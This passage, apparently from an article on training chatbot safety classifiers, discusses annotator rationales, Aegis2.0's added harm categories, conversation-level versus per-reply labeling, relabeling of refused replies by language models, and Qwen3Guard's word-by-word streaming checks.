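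Developers can also ask for reasons on only some outputs. Aegis2.0 annotators wrote free text when a harm fitted none of the listed categories, and Ghosh and colleagues used these notes to add nine categories. When annotators disagree about an output, it would be better to ask all of them for reasons than only the minority, since the majority's reasons may be the mistaken ones.

Labels on parts of a reply are the most expensive item in the table. Ghosh and colleagues did not even have annotators label the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply separately. To keep the task manageable, annotators gave each conversation a single label. This caused a problem when the chatbot refused a harmful prompt, because the refusal was part of a conversation labeled "unsafe". The team then had three language models relabel the replies in unsafe conversations, and filters trained on the new labels judged replies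 substantially better than filters trained on the original ones.

Raters would have to see the whole reply while labelling each part, because its passages affect one another. For the weight-loss reply, five such labels and one for the whole would be enough to distinguish a rater who thinks a week's fast is harmless from one who thinks it is dangerous but outweighed by the good advice. The labels would also be useful for a filter that works while the chatbot is still writing. One version of Qwen3Guard checks a reply word by word as it appears, so it could in principle allow the advice about vegetables and walking and stop the reply at the fast.
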